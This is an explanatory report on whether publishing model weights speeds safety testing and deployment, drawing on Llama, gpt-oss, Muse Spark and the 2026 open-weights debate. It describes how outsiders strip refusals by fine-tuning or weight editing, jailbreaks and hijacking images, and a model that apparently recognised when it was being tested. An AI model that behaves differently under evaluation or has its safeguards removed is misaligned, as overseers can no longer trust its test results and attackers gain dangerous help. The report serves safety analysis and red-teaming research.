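# Does open-sourcing a model speed up safety testing and deployment into specific domains?

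## The argument for open release and how to test it

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds to input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets customers use the model through a service, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. People often call open-weight models "open source", but most of their developers withhold the training data and code, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Some developers also restrict use by licence, as Meta does with its Llama models.

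Supporters of open release argue that if a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders will find faults and build tools that a single company would not have got round to. They say this lets hospitals, carmakers and cyber defence teams use the model sooner and more safely. The argument predicts faster testing, faster deployment and safer deployment, and each prediction needs its own evidence. For example, a hospital can start using a model the week it is released, and outsiders can start testing it that same week, without either knowing about the other.

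### Steps between closed and open

Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access to a model. At the first, a company uses the model only internally. At the second, outsiders can use it through a particular app or website. At the third, their own software can send it requests through an API, a programming interface. The fourth is hosted fine-tuning, which some developers sell. The customer supplies examples, and the developer trains the model further on them without releasing the weights. At the fifth, the public can download the weights. At the sixth and seventh, the developer also publishes the training data and code, with limits on use at the sixth and without them at the seventh.

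What a tester can learn about a model depends on their level of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A black-box tester sends prompts and reads answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and often lets the tester fine-tune the model on their own data. A white-box tester can inspect and change everything the model computes on the way to an answer. No one can try every possible prompt, so a black-box tester may miss the one that brings out a dangerous behaviour. A model trained to refuse certain requests can also look less capable than it is until somebody fine-tunes the refusals away.

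White-box access does not require publication, though. Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements in which a vetted tester works on site or through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers. A closed developer could therefore grant the depth of access that supporters of open release often cite. Only publication lets people test a model without applying, signing a confidentiality agreement, or having the developer decide whether they are qualified.

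*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) also notes that a company can change a hosted model without telling its users, while a downloaded copy of an open model stays the same. This matters to researchers who want to repeat an experiment, and it should matter to a hospital that has spent months checking one version.

Only people with a serious computing budget can test the largest open models. To run even a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally, a user needed at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors, which Solaiman and colleagues priced in the same paper at about $200,000, excluding servers. Renting processors is cheaper, and small models run on a personal computer.

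### The letter of July 2026

The most prominent statement of the argument came in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and American officials began to discuss restrictions. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by NVIDIA. By 3 August, more than 270 had signed, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter.

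The signatories write that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated across many teams". They cite the history of open-source software, which they say showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and they expect a broad community to examine models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They also acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They say organisations can "evaluate and adapt models to their own needs" and run them wherever the business requires.

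Three days later, NVIDIA announced an alliance to build shared security software. *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* emphasizes tools more than the letter does. An AI agent consists of a model and the software that gives it permissions, records its actions and blocks some of them. NVIDIA argues that many defenders can inspect and improve this software if it is open. The company also says the world needs both closed and open models.

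Between "many teams can look at the model" and "the model is safer in the clinic" there is some distance. To cover it, all of the following have to be true:

1. Opening the model brings in more testers than it would otherwise have had, or testers who look for different things.
2. Their tests bear on the use that somebody intends for the model.
3. Their findings reach someone who can act on them.
4. Other people can reuse the tools they build.
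5. Deployers, the organisations that put the model to use, wait for the results.

Supporters most often defend the claim that open release brings in extra testers, and it is plausible. Bengio and colleagues agree that publishing a model lets more people study it and probe it for weaknesses, and that this makes the discovery of harmful flaws more likely, "though this is not guaranteed". In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add that having the weights makes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) more realistic than sending prompts to a service, because testers can use the same tools as a real attacker. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models.

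It is harder to ensure that outside testing is relevant to a specific domain. A thousand people trying to extract bomb-making instructions from a model will learn a lot about its refusals but nothing about whether it misreads a drug chart. The ease of adapting open models also complicates testing. Bengio and colleagues list legal drafting, medical note-taking and support for minority languages among the adaptations that open weights make easier, and add that users can keep sensitive data at home by running the model on their own devices. But fine-tuning changes the model, and Tse and colleagues report that even fine-tuning on ordinary data, with no harmful intent, can weaken its safety training. The version a hospital uses may therefore differ from the one outsiders tested, so someone has to test it again.

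Findings also have to reach someone who can fix the model. For a closed model, that is clearly the developer, because it runs the only copy. The developer of an open model can publish a better version, but a hosting company, a start-up that fine-tuned the model and a hospital's IT department may each run a separate copy, and a conference paper about the fault may reach none of them. However, any of them can repair its own copy without waiting for the developer, which a closed model's customers cannot do.

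Reusable tools are the part of the argument that supports the prediction of *faster* deployment. If someone has already built software to run a model on cheap hardware, or a guard model that checks its outputs for prohibited content, the next hospital saves that work, whether or not anyone has tested the model on patients.

The letter offers little reason to think deployers will wait for a model to be tested. Its signatories say that organisations can evaluate open models for themselves, which is true, but organisations can also use a model without evaluating it first. Open release does nothing to make them wait. If anything, it removes a source of delay, since a gatekeeper who would have delayed the tester would have delayed the hospital too. Something else has to make deployers wait, such as a regulator, a contract or a cautious medical director. This looks like the weakest part of the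 argument, and how often deployers wait anyway is an empirical question.

### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the letter on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He accepted the letter's points about access, competition and customers' control, but rejected its claims that "open-weights models necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards" and that wide access must favour defence over attack. He thought the reverse at least as likely. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed,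 and thinks the results should be used to determine whether open models pose extra risk.

Amodei argues against a slightly stronger claim than the signatories made. The word "necessarily" is his. They wrote that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety, although they did not hedge their sentence about defensive capability. The two sides also have different dangers in mind: misuse, such as a model helping a terrorist, and error, such as a model getting a dose wrong. Safeguards do little against a terrorist who can remove them, but a hospital has every reason to keep them on. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei about viruses and still think that open release improves the testing of a tool for reading X-rays.

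Both sides have money at stake. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* that NVIDIA gains from any model that increases demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to go public, make their money by selling access to models that nobody else has. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of lobbying to hobble Chinese competitors that threaten its business, which Amodei denied. Companies' positions don't always match their financial interests, since OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though they sell mostly closed models. Neither the letter nor the reply contains much evidence about what happened to any particular model after its release.

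### The closed model to compare with

Closed models sometimes do "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", as the signatories warn. But outsiders do test the most capable closed models, so for those systems, comparing a widely tested open model with an untested closed one unfairly favors the open model.

The United States government tests some models before release. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that in May 2026 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, adding to its 2024 arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In August the administration previewed a voluntary framework with a 30-day review period before release. According to *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities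 and excluded open ones. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering extending it to open models. Under the framework as previewed, a leading closed model could get a government test before release, but an equally capable open model would not.

Outsiders still often lack the time and access to test closed models well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that testers often get far less. For example, external evaluators had about a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers write that testers can usually find only the obvious weaknesses in that time, because they cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that broke. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access is often limited to black-box use and depends on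 the developer's discretion.

The closed alternative is a model that a few chosen people have examined briefly from the outside. Open release could well improve on that. Whether it did in a given case depends on whether the tester needed the weights to be open. A team that typed questions into an open model and scored the answers could have done the same with a closed one through its API, so its results are weak evidence for openness. Tests count in favour of open release if they required fine-tuning or a look at the internals, used patient records that could not leave the building, or were run by someone the developer would have turned away.

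### Why nobody can recall an open model

A developer can also withdraw a closed model after somebody finds a fault, but it cannot recall an open one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and people outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model that is downloaded more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If outsiders found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

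*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the developer of a closed model can update its safety filters, watch how people use the model, cut off an account or shut the whole service down. A developer that publishes the model loses these controls over the downloaded copies. Hosting sites can delete a file, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but each deployer decides whether to install it. Tse and colleagues describe release as a one-way step for this reason, whereas a company can still open a closed model later.

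The permanence of released weights appeals to a careful hospital because nobody can alter its model overnight. For everybody else, it makes testing before publication more valuable. Some developers have begun to decide separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to offer it for download. ChinaTechNews reported in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind several leading open models, adopted a policy on 3 December 2026 under which clearance for its hosted service does not carry over to the weights. This fits the wider practice of staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and reviews the evidence before each step.

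### Four dates

Claims about speed call for dates, and four are enough to check most of the argument in any one case.

*Release* is the first day the public can download an open model's weights or customers can use a closed model.

The date of the *first relevant outside test* is the day people outside the company first report a result on the task or attack in question. A general-knowledge exam score does not count for a model that will triage emergency patients.

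The *fix* date is the first day a deployer could obtain a remedy for the problem found, whether a corrected version, a guard model or a clear restriction on use. Some findings have no fix date, which is also informative.

*Deployment* is the first use on real patients, roads or networks. Press releases tend to come earlier.

The time from release to the first relevant test measures testing speed, and the time from release to deployment measures deployment speed. Safety depends on whether the test and the fix come before deployment. With staged release, the test can come before the release.

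In a hypothetical example, two companies each launch a model on 1 March that summarises patients' medication lists. One company publishes its model's weights, while the other sells access through a service under a contract that forbids clinical use until a trial has finished. Both models sometimes confuse micrograms with milligrams.

| | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 March | 1 March |
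| First relevant outside test | 22 March | 1 June |
| Fix available | 12 April | 8 June |
| Deployment in a hospital | 15 March | 1 July |

Outsiders found the fault in the open model in three weeks, compared with three months for the closed one, and the open model was also deployed sooner. But the hospital with the open model had been using it for a week when the finding appeared and for four weeks when a fix became available, and it still had to hear about the fix and install it. The closed model no longer had the fault when it was first used on a patient. If the hospital with the open model had waited until 12 April and installed the fix before starting, it would still have started more than eleven weeks before the other hospital, with the same repair.

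## Llama: what outside researchers and toolmakers did with an open model family

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Outsiders have had years to examine and build on these models, so if open release attracts testers and toolmakers, they should be easy to find for Llama.

### What researchers did with the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) tried to count what researchers do with open models that they cannot do with closed ones. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. They chose eight open model families, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, and searched for papers that named one in the title or abstract. For each family they reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers from 2019 to 2024, about 550 in all.

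In 258 of those papers, researchers did something that required the weights. The count was 58 of 100 for Llama 2 and 50 of 100 for Llama 3. Many of the remaining papers mentioned a model without using it. The CSET team also excluded papers in which researchers only prompted an open model, because they could have done the same with a closed one. For comparison, the team found 137 papers in which researchers used the closed models GPT-3, GPT-4 or Claude 3.

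The team sorted all this work into eight kinds of use:

| Use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a particular task | 67% | Partly |
| Examination | Analyse its internals | 27% | Partly |
| Compression | Shrink it to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
| Modification | Change it in other ways, for example to handle longer documents | 16% | No |
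| Continued pretraining | Widen its general knowledge with a large body of new text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a text model to an image model | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on particular chips | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Send inputs and read the outputs | Left out | Yes |

Many papers involved more than one use, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

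Researchers did little with closed models besides prompt them. All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 involved prompting and none involved fine-tuning, although OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service. The CSET team had to search separately to find eight papers that involved fine-tuning GPT-3 or its successor, GPT-3.5.

Researchers also took up Llama 3 quickly. By January 2025, nine months after its release, 226 papers with at least two citations mentioned it in the title or abstract. If the rest resemble the 100 the team reviewed, more than 100 of them needed the weights, and Meta did not have to vet their authors. Universities contributed to 87% of the 258 papers and companies to half. This fits the claim that open release reaches people who could not have trained such a model, though universities also publish more than anyone else.

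Miller and colleagues classified papers by what people did to a model, whatever their purpose, so the classification doesn't show how much of this work made anything safer. A paper on teaching a model Chinese vocabulary counts the same as one that exposes a security hole. Some of the work clearly bears on safety. One team used its knowledge of a model's internals to craft images that took control of the model's output more than 80% of the time. Other teams worked on specific domains, including one that trained Llama 2 on medical articles and guidelines. A better medical model is a step towards clinical use, but it still needs to be tested in the clinic.

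The sample also favours well-cited papers and misses any that used Llama without naming it in the title or abstract. It excludes hospitals and companies that never publish, and it ends in 2024. Because the team set aside papers that only prompted open models, the sample can't show what share of all research on open models depended on their being open. The study is good evidence that outsiders do different things when they have the weights, but it doesn't count faults found or fixed.

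### What the weights add to a safety test

If a hospital suspects that its model confuses micrograms with milligrams, as in the earlier example, it can confirm the fault with prompts alone, because one such error proves that the model can make it. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) agree in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that a closed model is enough to show that a behaviour exists. The weights matter when the hospital wants to know why the model makes the mistake, whether fine-tuning has made it worse, or whether a repair has worked.

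To find out why a model gets some prompts wrong, a tester runs it on those prompts and on others that it gets right. A language model processes text in layers, and the tester records the numbers that each layer passes to the next. If the numbers in one layer differ consistently between the two groups, that layer may be involved in the errors. The tester then changes those numbers, keeps everything else the same, and runs the prompts again. If the errors disappear, the tester has found part of the cause and can look for other prompts that trigger it, which would be much harder with only the wrong answers.

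Miller and colleagues describe similar work by researchers in Singapore on Llama 2 and Mistral, a French open model. The researchers identified several layers that were critical for safety and edited them, without waiting for either developer to produce a fix. The edited models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and still performed well on harmless requests.

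A tester with the weights can also read the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. Michaelov and colleagues use medical diagnosis as their example, since a doctor would want to know how confident the model is in its first choice. The user of a chat service can only ask the model how sure it is, and the reply may not match those probabilities.

If the hospital has the weights, it can fine-tune the model on its own records without sending them anywhere, control how the training works, and repeat the dosing test after each round to check how the adapted model behaves. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the CSET team used as its benchmark for closed models, was much more limited. As of June 2025, a customer could upload up to 512 megabytes of data unless OpenAI agreed to more, choose between three training methods, and adjust a few settings. OpenAI had halved the upload limit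 during the CSET project, which could have disrupted experiments already under way.

To check a repair, a tester has to compare the model before and after it, with nothing else changed. A hosted model may change in the meantime. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which performance differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat the test on those versions of GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has withdrawn them. Even with fixed weights, a model's answers can vary with the hardware and software, so a careful tester records both.

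Closed providers could remove most of this gap by letting testers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available, returning probabilities, and switching off the hidden instructions and filters around the model. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that gave the necessary assurances about versions. If a provider also added the supervised white-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe, a vetted tester would have nearly everything a download offers. But wider access exposes more of the companies' intellectual property, so they have commercial reasons to limit it.

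Even a small restriction on access can keep a team from finding out whether a model is fit to deploy. One group in the CSET sample fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to plan a self-driving car's movements. OpenAI's service did not let them measure how long the model took to produce a plan, so they could not tell whether it was fast enough to drive on a real road.

### Tools and the steps they shorten

A downloaded model needs an inference engine, the software that loads the weights onto processors and turns requests into answers. vLLM, a widely used engine, is built to serve many requests at once, while llama.cpp began as a way to run Llama on ordinary computers. A hospital that uses either one can skip months of engineering between downloading a model and letting staff try it.

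These tools carry over from one model to the next, so a company that publishes a model today can rely on years of other people's work. Meta released Muse Spark Open, a much larger model than any Llama, in October 2026. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), it already worked with vLLM, llama.cpp and several other engines. The PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* lists vLLM as one of six open projects the foundation now hosts.

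Customers of a closed model don't need an inference engine, though, because the provider runs the model. These tools mostly remove a delay that open models create. They give an open model an advantage only if the customer cannot use the provider's service, for example because patient data must stay in the building.

Some toolmakers also compress models to run on cheaper machines. For instance, Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* offers a ready-to-run compressed version of a smaller Meta model. But compression can change how a model behaves. Miller and colleagues describe a study in which extreme compression significantly reduced Llama 3's performance. A hospital that installs a compressed copy therefore cannot assume that results for the original apply.

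Fine-tuning libraries shorten the next step, adapting the model to a task. One of them, DeepSpeed, spreads training across many processors. InfoQ (2025) describes it as part of an open set of tools for work ranging from experiments to large-scale use. Closed providers offer their own fine-tuning services, which are easier to set up but allow less control.

Evaluation suites shorten testing. They bundle test questions with a method of scoring the answers, so testers don't have to invent either. A suite that needs only the model's answers works equally well on a closed model. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model* describes the use of one suite, PropensityBench, on Muse Spark, whose weights Meta had not published. PropensityBench gives a model simulated tools and measures how often it chooses a dangerous action, such as overriding an industrial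 safety warning.

With a guard model, deployers don't have to build their own filter. Meta published Llama Guard in 2023. It classifies a user's message or a model's reply as safe or unsafe, and the surrounding software can then block unsafe text. Because Llama Guard works on text alone, a company can place it in front of a closed model as easily as an open one. OpenAI has since published its own guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard. Neither is much help with the hospital's dosing problem, since a sentence containing a wrong dose looks like any other. Other fields need tools made for their own kinds of error, such as simulators for driving.

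So the tools that deal most directly with safety depend least on whether the model under test is open. PropensityBench and Llama Guard are useful to many people because their makers shared *them*. The tools that need a model's weights mainly help people run and adapt it, which supports the claim about faster deployment more than the claim about safer deployment.

### Fine-tuning can undo the safety training

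Fine-tuning, the most common use in the CSET sample, can also accidentally damage a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) further trained a small Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers, of the kind a company might use to make a model more helpful. Both models then answered harmful requests more often than before, although the training data contained nothing meant to cause this. Careless training settings could make the damage worse.

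The paper came out in October 2023, only three months after Meta released Llama 2. But it also tested a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and found the same problem there. The finding therefore doesn't show that open release speeds up safety testing.

Someone who wants to remove the safeguards can do much more. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI security non-profit, measured how much more dangerous an open model becomes without its safeguards. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (individual weights), removing the safeguards by further training and by changing the weights directly.

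Their measure multiplies two numbers. One is the share of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry or hacking that the model answers correctly, a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The other is the share of openly dangerous requests that it complies with. A hypothetical model that answers 80% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of the requests scores 0.04. A modified copy that answers just as many correctly but complies with 90% of the requests scores 0.72. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, here 0.68.

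Most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the modified ones complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' knowledge. With or without them, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. The gap between the original and modified models grows with size because refusals keep the original models' scores low even as their knowledge increases. A large model therefore looks about as harmless as a small one until somebody removes its safeguards. A developer who tests only the finished product will miss this, and the FAR.AI researchers knew of no tests by Meta on versions of Llama without safeguards. Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it did not report its methods or results.

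The toolkit is a good example of what supporters of open release have in mind, because its makers needed the weights, looked for something the developer apparently had not looked for, and published their code for others to use. They built on earlier tools, using vLLM to run the models and Llama Guard to sort their test questions. They also used a closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, to judge the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions. By its ratings, fine-tuning typically made the answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although the drop was smaller for larger models. This matters to ordinary deployers because the answers got worse even when the training data was harmless.

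Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, Llama and Qwen, and neither had safeguards designed to survive tampering. Multiplying knowledge by compliance also gives only a rough measure of danger, and may overstate it if a model is worse at carrying out a harmful request than at passing a multiple-choice test. But the safeguards of other open models are also easy to defeat. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a later project with FAR.AI, in which researchers got past the safeguards of all 21 leading open models they tested.

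Outsiders found this weakness quickly and have confirmed it repeatedly, but a fix has been much slower. In March 2026, more than two years after the Llama 2 result, Casper and colleagues still found little research on safety tools made specifically for open weights, and they listed 16 unsolved technical problems. They do not count filters such as Llama Guard among these tools. They write that publishing a filter alongside a model can be valuable, but anyone who has the model can switch the filter off. They also doubt that any safeguard inside a model can survive enough determined retraining, so the realistic goal is to make removing it slow and expensive.

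One promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less knowledge to unlock. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work better for whole areas of science than for habits such as refusing harmful requests, and one attempt on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering also has to happen before training, so an outsider who discovers a problem in a published Llama model cannot use it to fix that model.

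A hospital that keeps its safeguards on mainly has to worry about accidental damage, which it can detect by rerunning the safety tests after fine-tuning. The tools are free, but open release does not provide the hospital with someone responsible for running them.

### Llama in government and defence

National security is a useful domain to follow because the date Meta allowed it is clear. NDTV reported that Llama's licence had prohibited military use and work on warfare, nuclear applications and espionage. On 4 November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced it in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. Meta extended the offer to similar bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

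Contractors were already working with Llama on the day of the announcement. According to Fortune (2024), Oracle was adapting it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents to help technicians diagnose faults faster, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it for national security teams, for uses including planning. Lockheed Martin (2024) said it had built Llama into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's own premises. Adapting a model and running it in-house are two of the advantages that supporters of open weights promise.

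It is unclear what tests the contractors ran before anyone relied on these systems. Defence companies often keep such results private, so the contractors may have run tests without publishing them, in which case outsiders could not check or reuse the results. Published refusal rates for the original Llama are a poor substitute for tests of a contractor's fine-tuned copy on maintenance documents.

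Openness did not clearly get Llama into this field sooner, either. Contractors could download Llama 2 from July 2023, but Meta's licence kept them from using it for military work until the company made its exception 16 months later. Anthropic offered its closed Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies at about the same time. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, both companies relied on contractors to meet government security and procurement requirements. The developers' policies and the government's rules seem to have affected the timing more than the availability of the weights did.

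### Meta's releases after Llama

Meta no longer routinely publishes its best models. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* linked this break with Llama to the pressure to earn back Meta's spending on AI. Muse Spark scored 52 on a capability index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The two Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13 at their launch a year earlier.

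Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found an important problem in Meta's Muse Spark even though the model's weights had not been published. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, Apollo found that the model recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. This makes test results harder to trust, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Meta investigated and found signs that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them concerned with dangerous capabilities.

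Meta resumed open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and argued that a few companies should not control the most powerful AI. Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presented it as the leading American open model. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reported that Meta had introduced its newer Wonder models three days earlier and kept them closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons,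 according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

Under this arrangement, customers and invited testers can spend months with a hosted model before a version becomes available for download. Six months passed between Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*, Meta gave the open version extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when run without other protections, and said the model had passed the company's own criteria for release. FAR.AI's experiments on Llama 3 suggest testing that training by trying to remove it and measuring what the model will then do. Anyone with enough computing power can now try this on Muse Spark Open, but Meta can no longer withdraw the model if the result is bad.

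## gpt-oss: a public contest to find flaws after release

FAR.AI's work on Llama suggested that developers should test an open model with its safeguards removed. OpenAI did this with its two open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them. It had planned to launch them in mid-July 2025, but a week before the launch its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*.

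OpenAI released both models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single data-centre processor, and gpt-oss-20b runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model comes close to o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, on tests of reasoning and coding.

### The worst-case study

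Developers of open models had usually estimated the risk of misuse by measuring how often the finished model refused harmful requests, and few had published more demanding tests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead measured how dangerous OpenAI's researchers could make gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch.

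First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It almost entirely stopped refusing and kept its general abilities. Then they trained it in two dangerous fields. For biology, they improved its use of a web browser and gave it specialist questions to practise on. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model is rated "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The model still scored below o3 on professional-level puzzles,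 and neither model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without help.

OpenAI also wanted to know whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of three Chinese open models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) scored close to gpt-oss. The researchers had not retrained those three models, so they had probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. They concluded that gpt-oss added only a small risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

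That conclusion depended partly on timing. OpenAI started with DeepSeek R1 as its main comparison, and the other two models came out during the work. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that tested gpt-oss for OpenAI, had found that the retrained version generally did better than R1. gpt-oss stood out less once the newer models were included. If every developer compares its model with the latest open rival, each release can seem to add little risk while open models as a group become dangerous. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

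They also admit that an attacker with better data or tools might get more out of the model. Filtering the training data had not helped much. OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without this reduction.

### What outside reviewers changed before release

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review its method. They received a draft of the study, details of the training data and an hour with the study's researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked urgent.

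Some of these improved the study substantially. METR (2025) asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so the result could have determined whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. METR also recommended training gpt-oss on material more like the test. OpenAI added procedures containing deliberate errors to the training data, which made its simulated attacker more capable.

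METR's review was limited, though. The reviewers worked from documents and from transcripts of an earlier experiment on o4-mini, and they did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval for its public account, and OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft. METR could check the experiments but not the standard OpenAI used to interpret them, because OpenAI did not share its thresholds for High capability in biology, which it said it had set in advance.

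None of this outside work required public weights, but the plan to publish them gave OpenAI a strong reason to arrange it.

### The contest

On the day it released gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI opened a contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, to find flaws in the model. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) offered ten prizes of $50,000 each. Entrants had until 26 August to submit up to five previously unreported flaws, with evidence that others could reproduce. The organisers were interested in problems such as deception, sabotage, leaks of private data and models that behave differently when they detect a test. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and included the researcher Neel Nanda. They scored each flaw for severity, the number of people it could affect, novelty, reproducibility and what it added to testing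 methods.

The contest attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a German machine-learning centre. Judging was scheduled to run until 11 September. Fifteen of the teams presented their work at an online workshop in October, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* by ndurner, one of the entrants.

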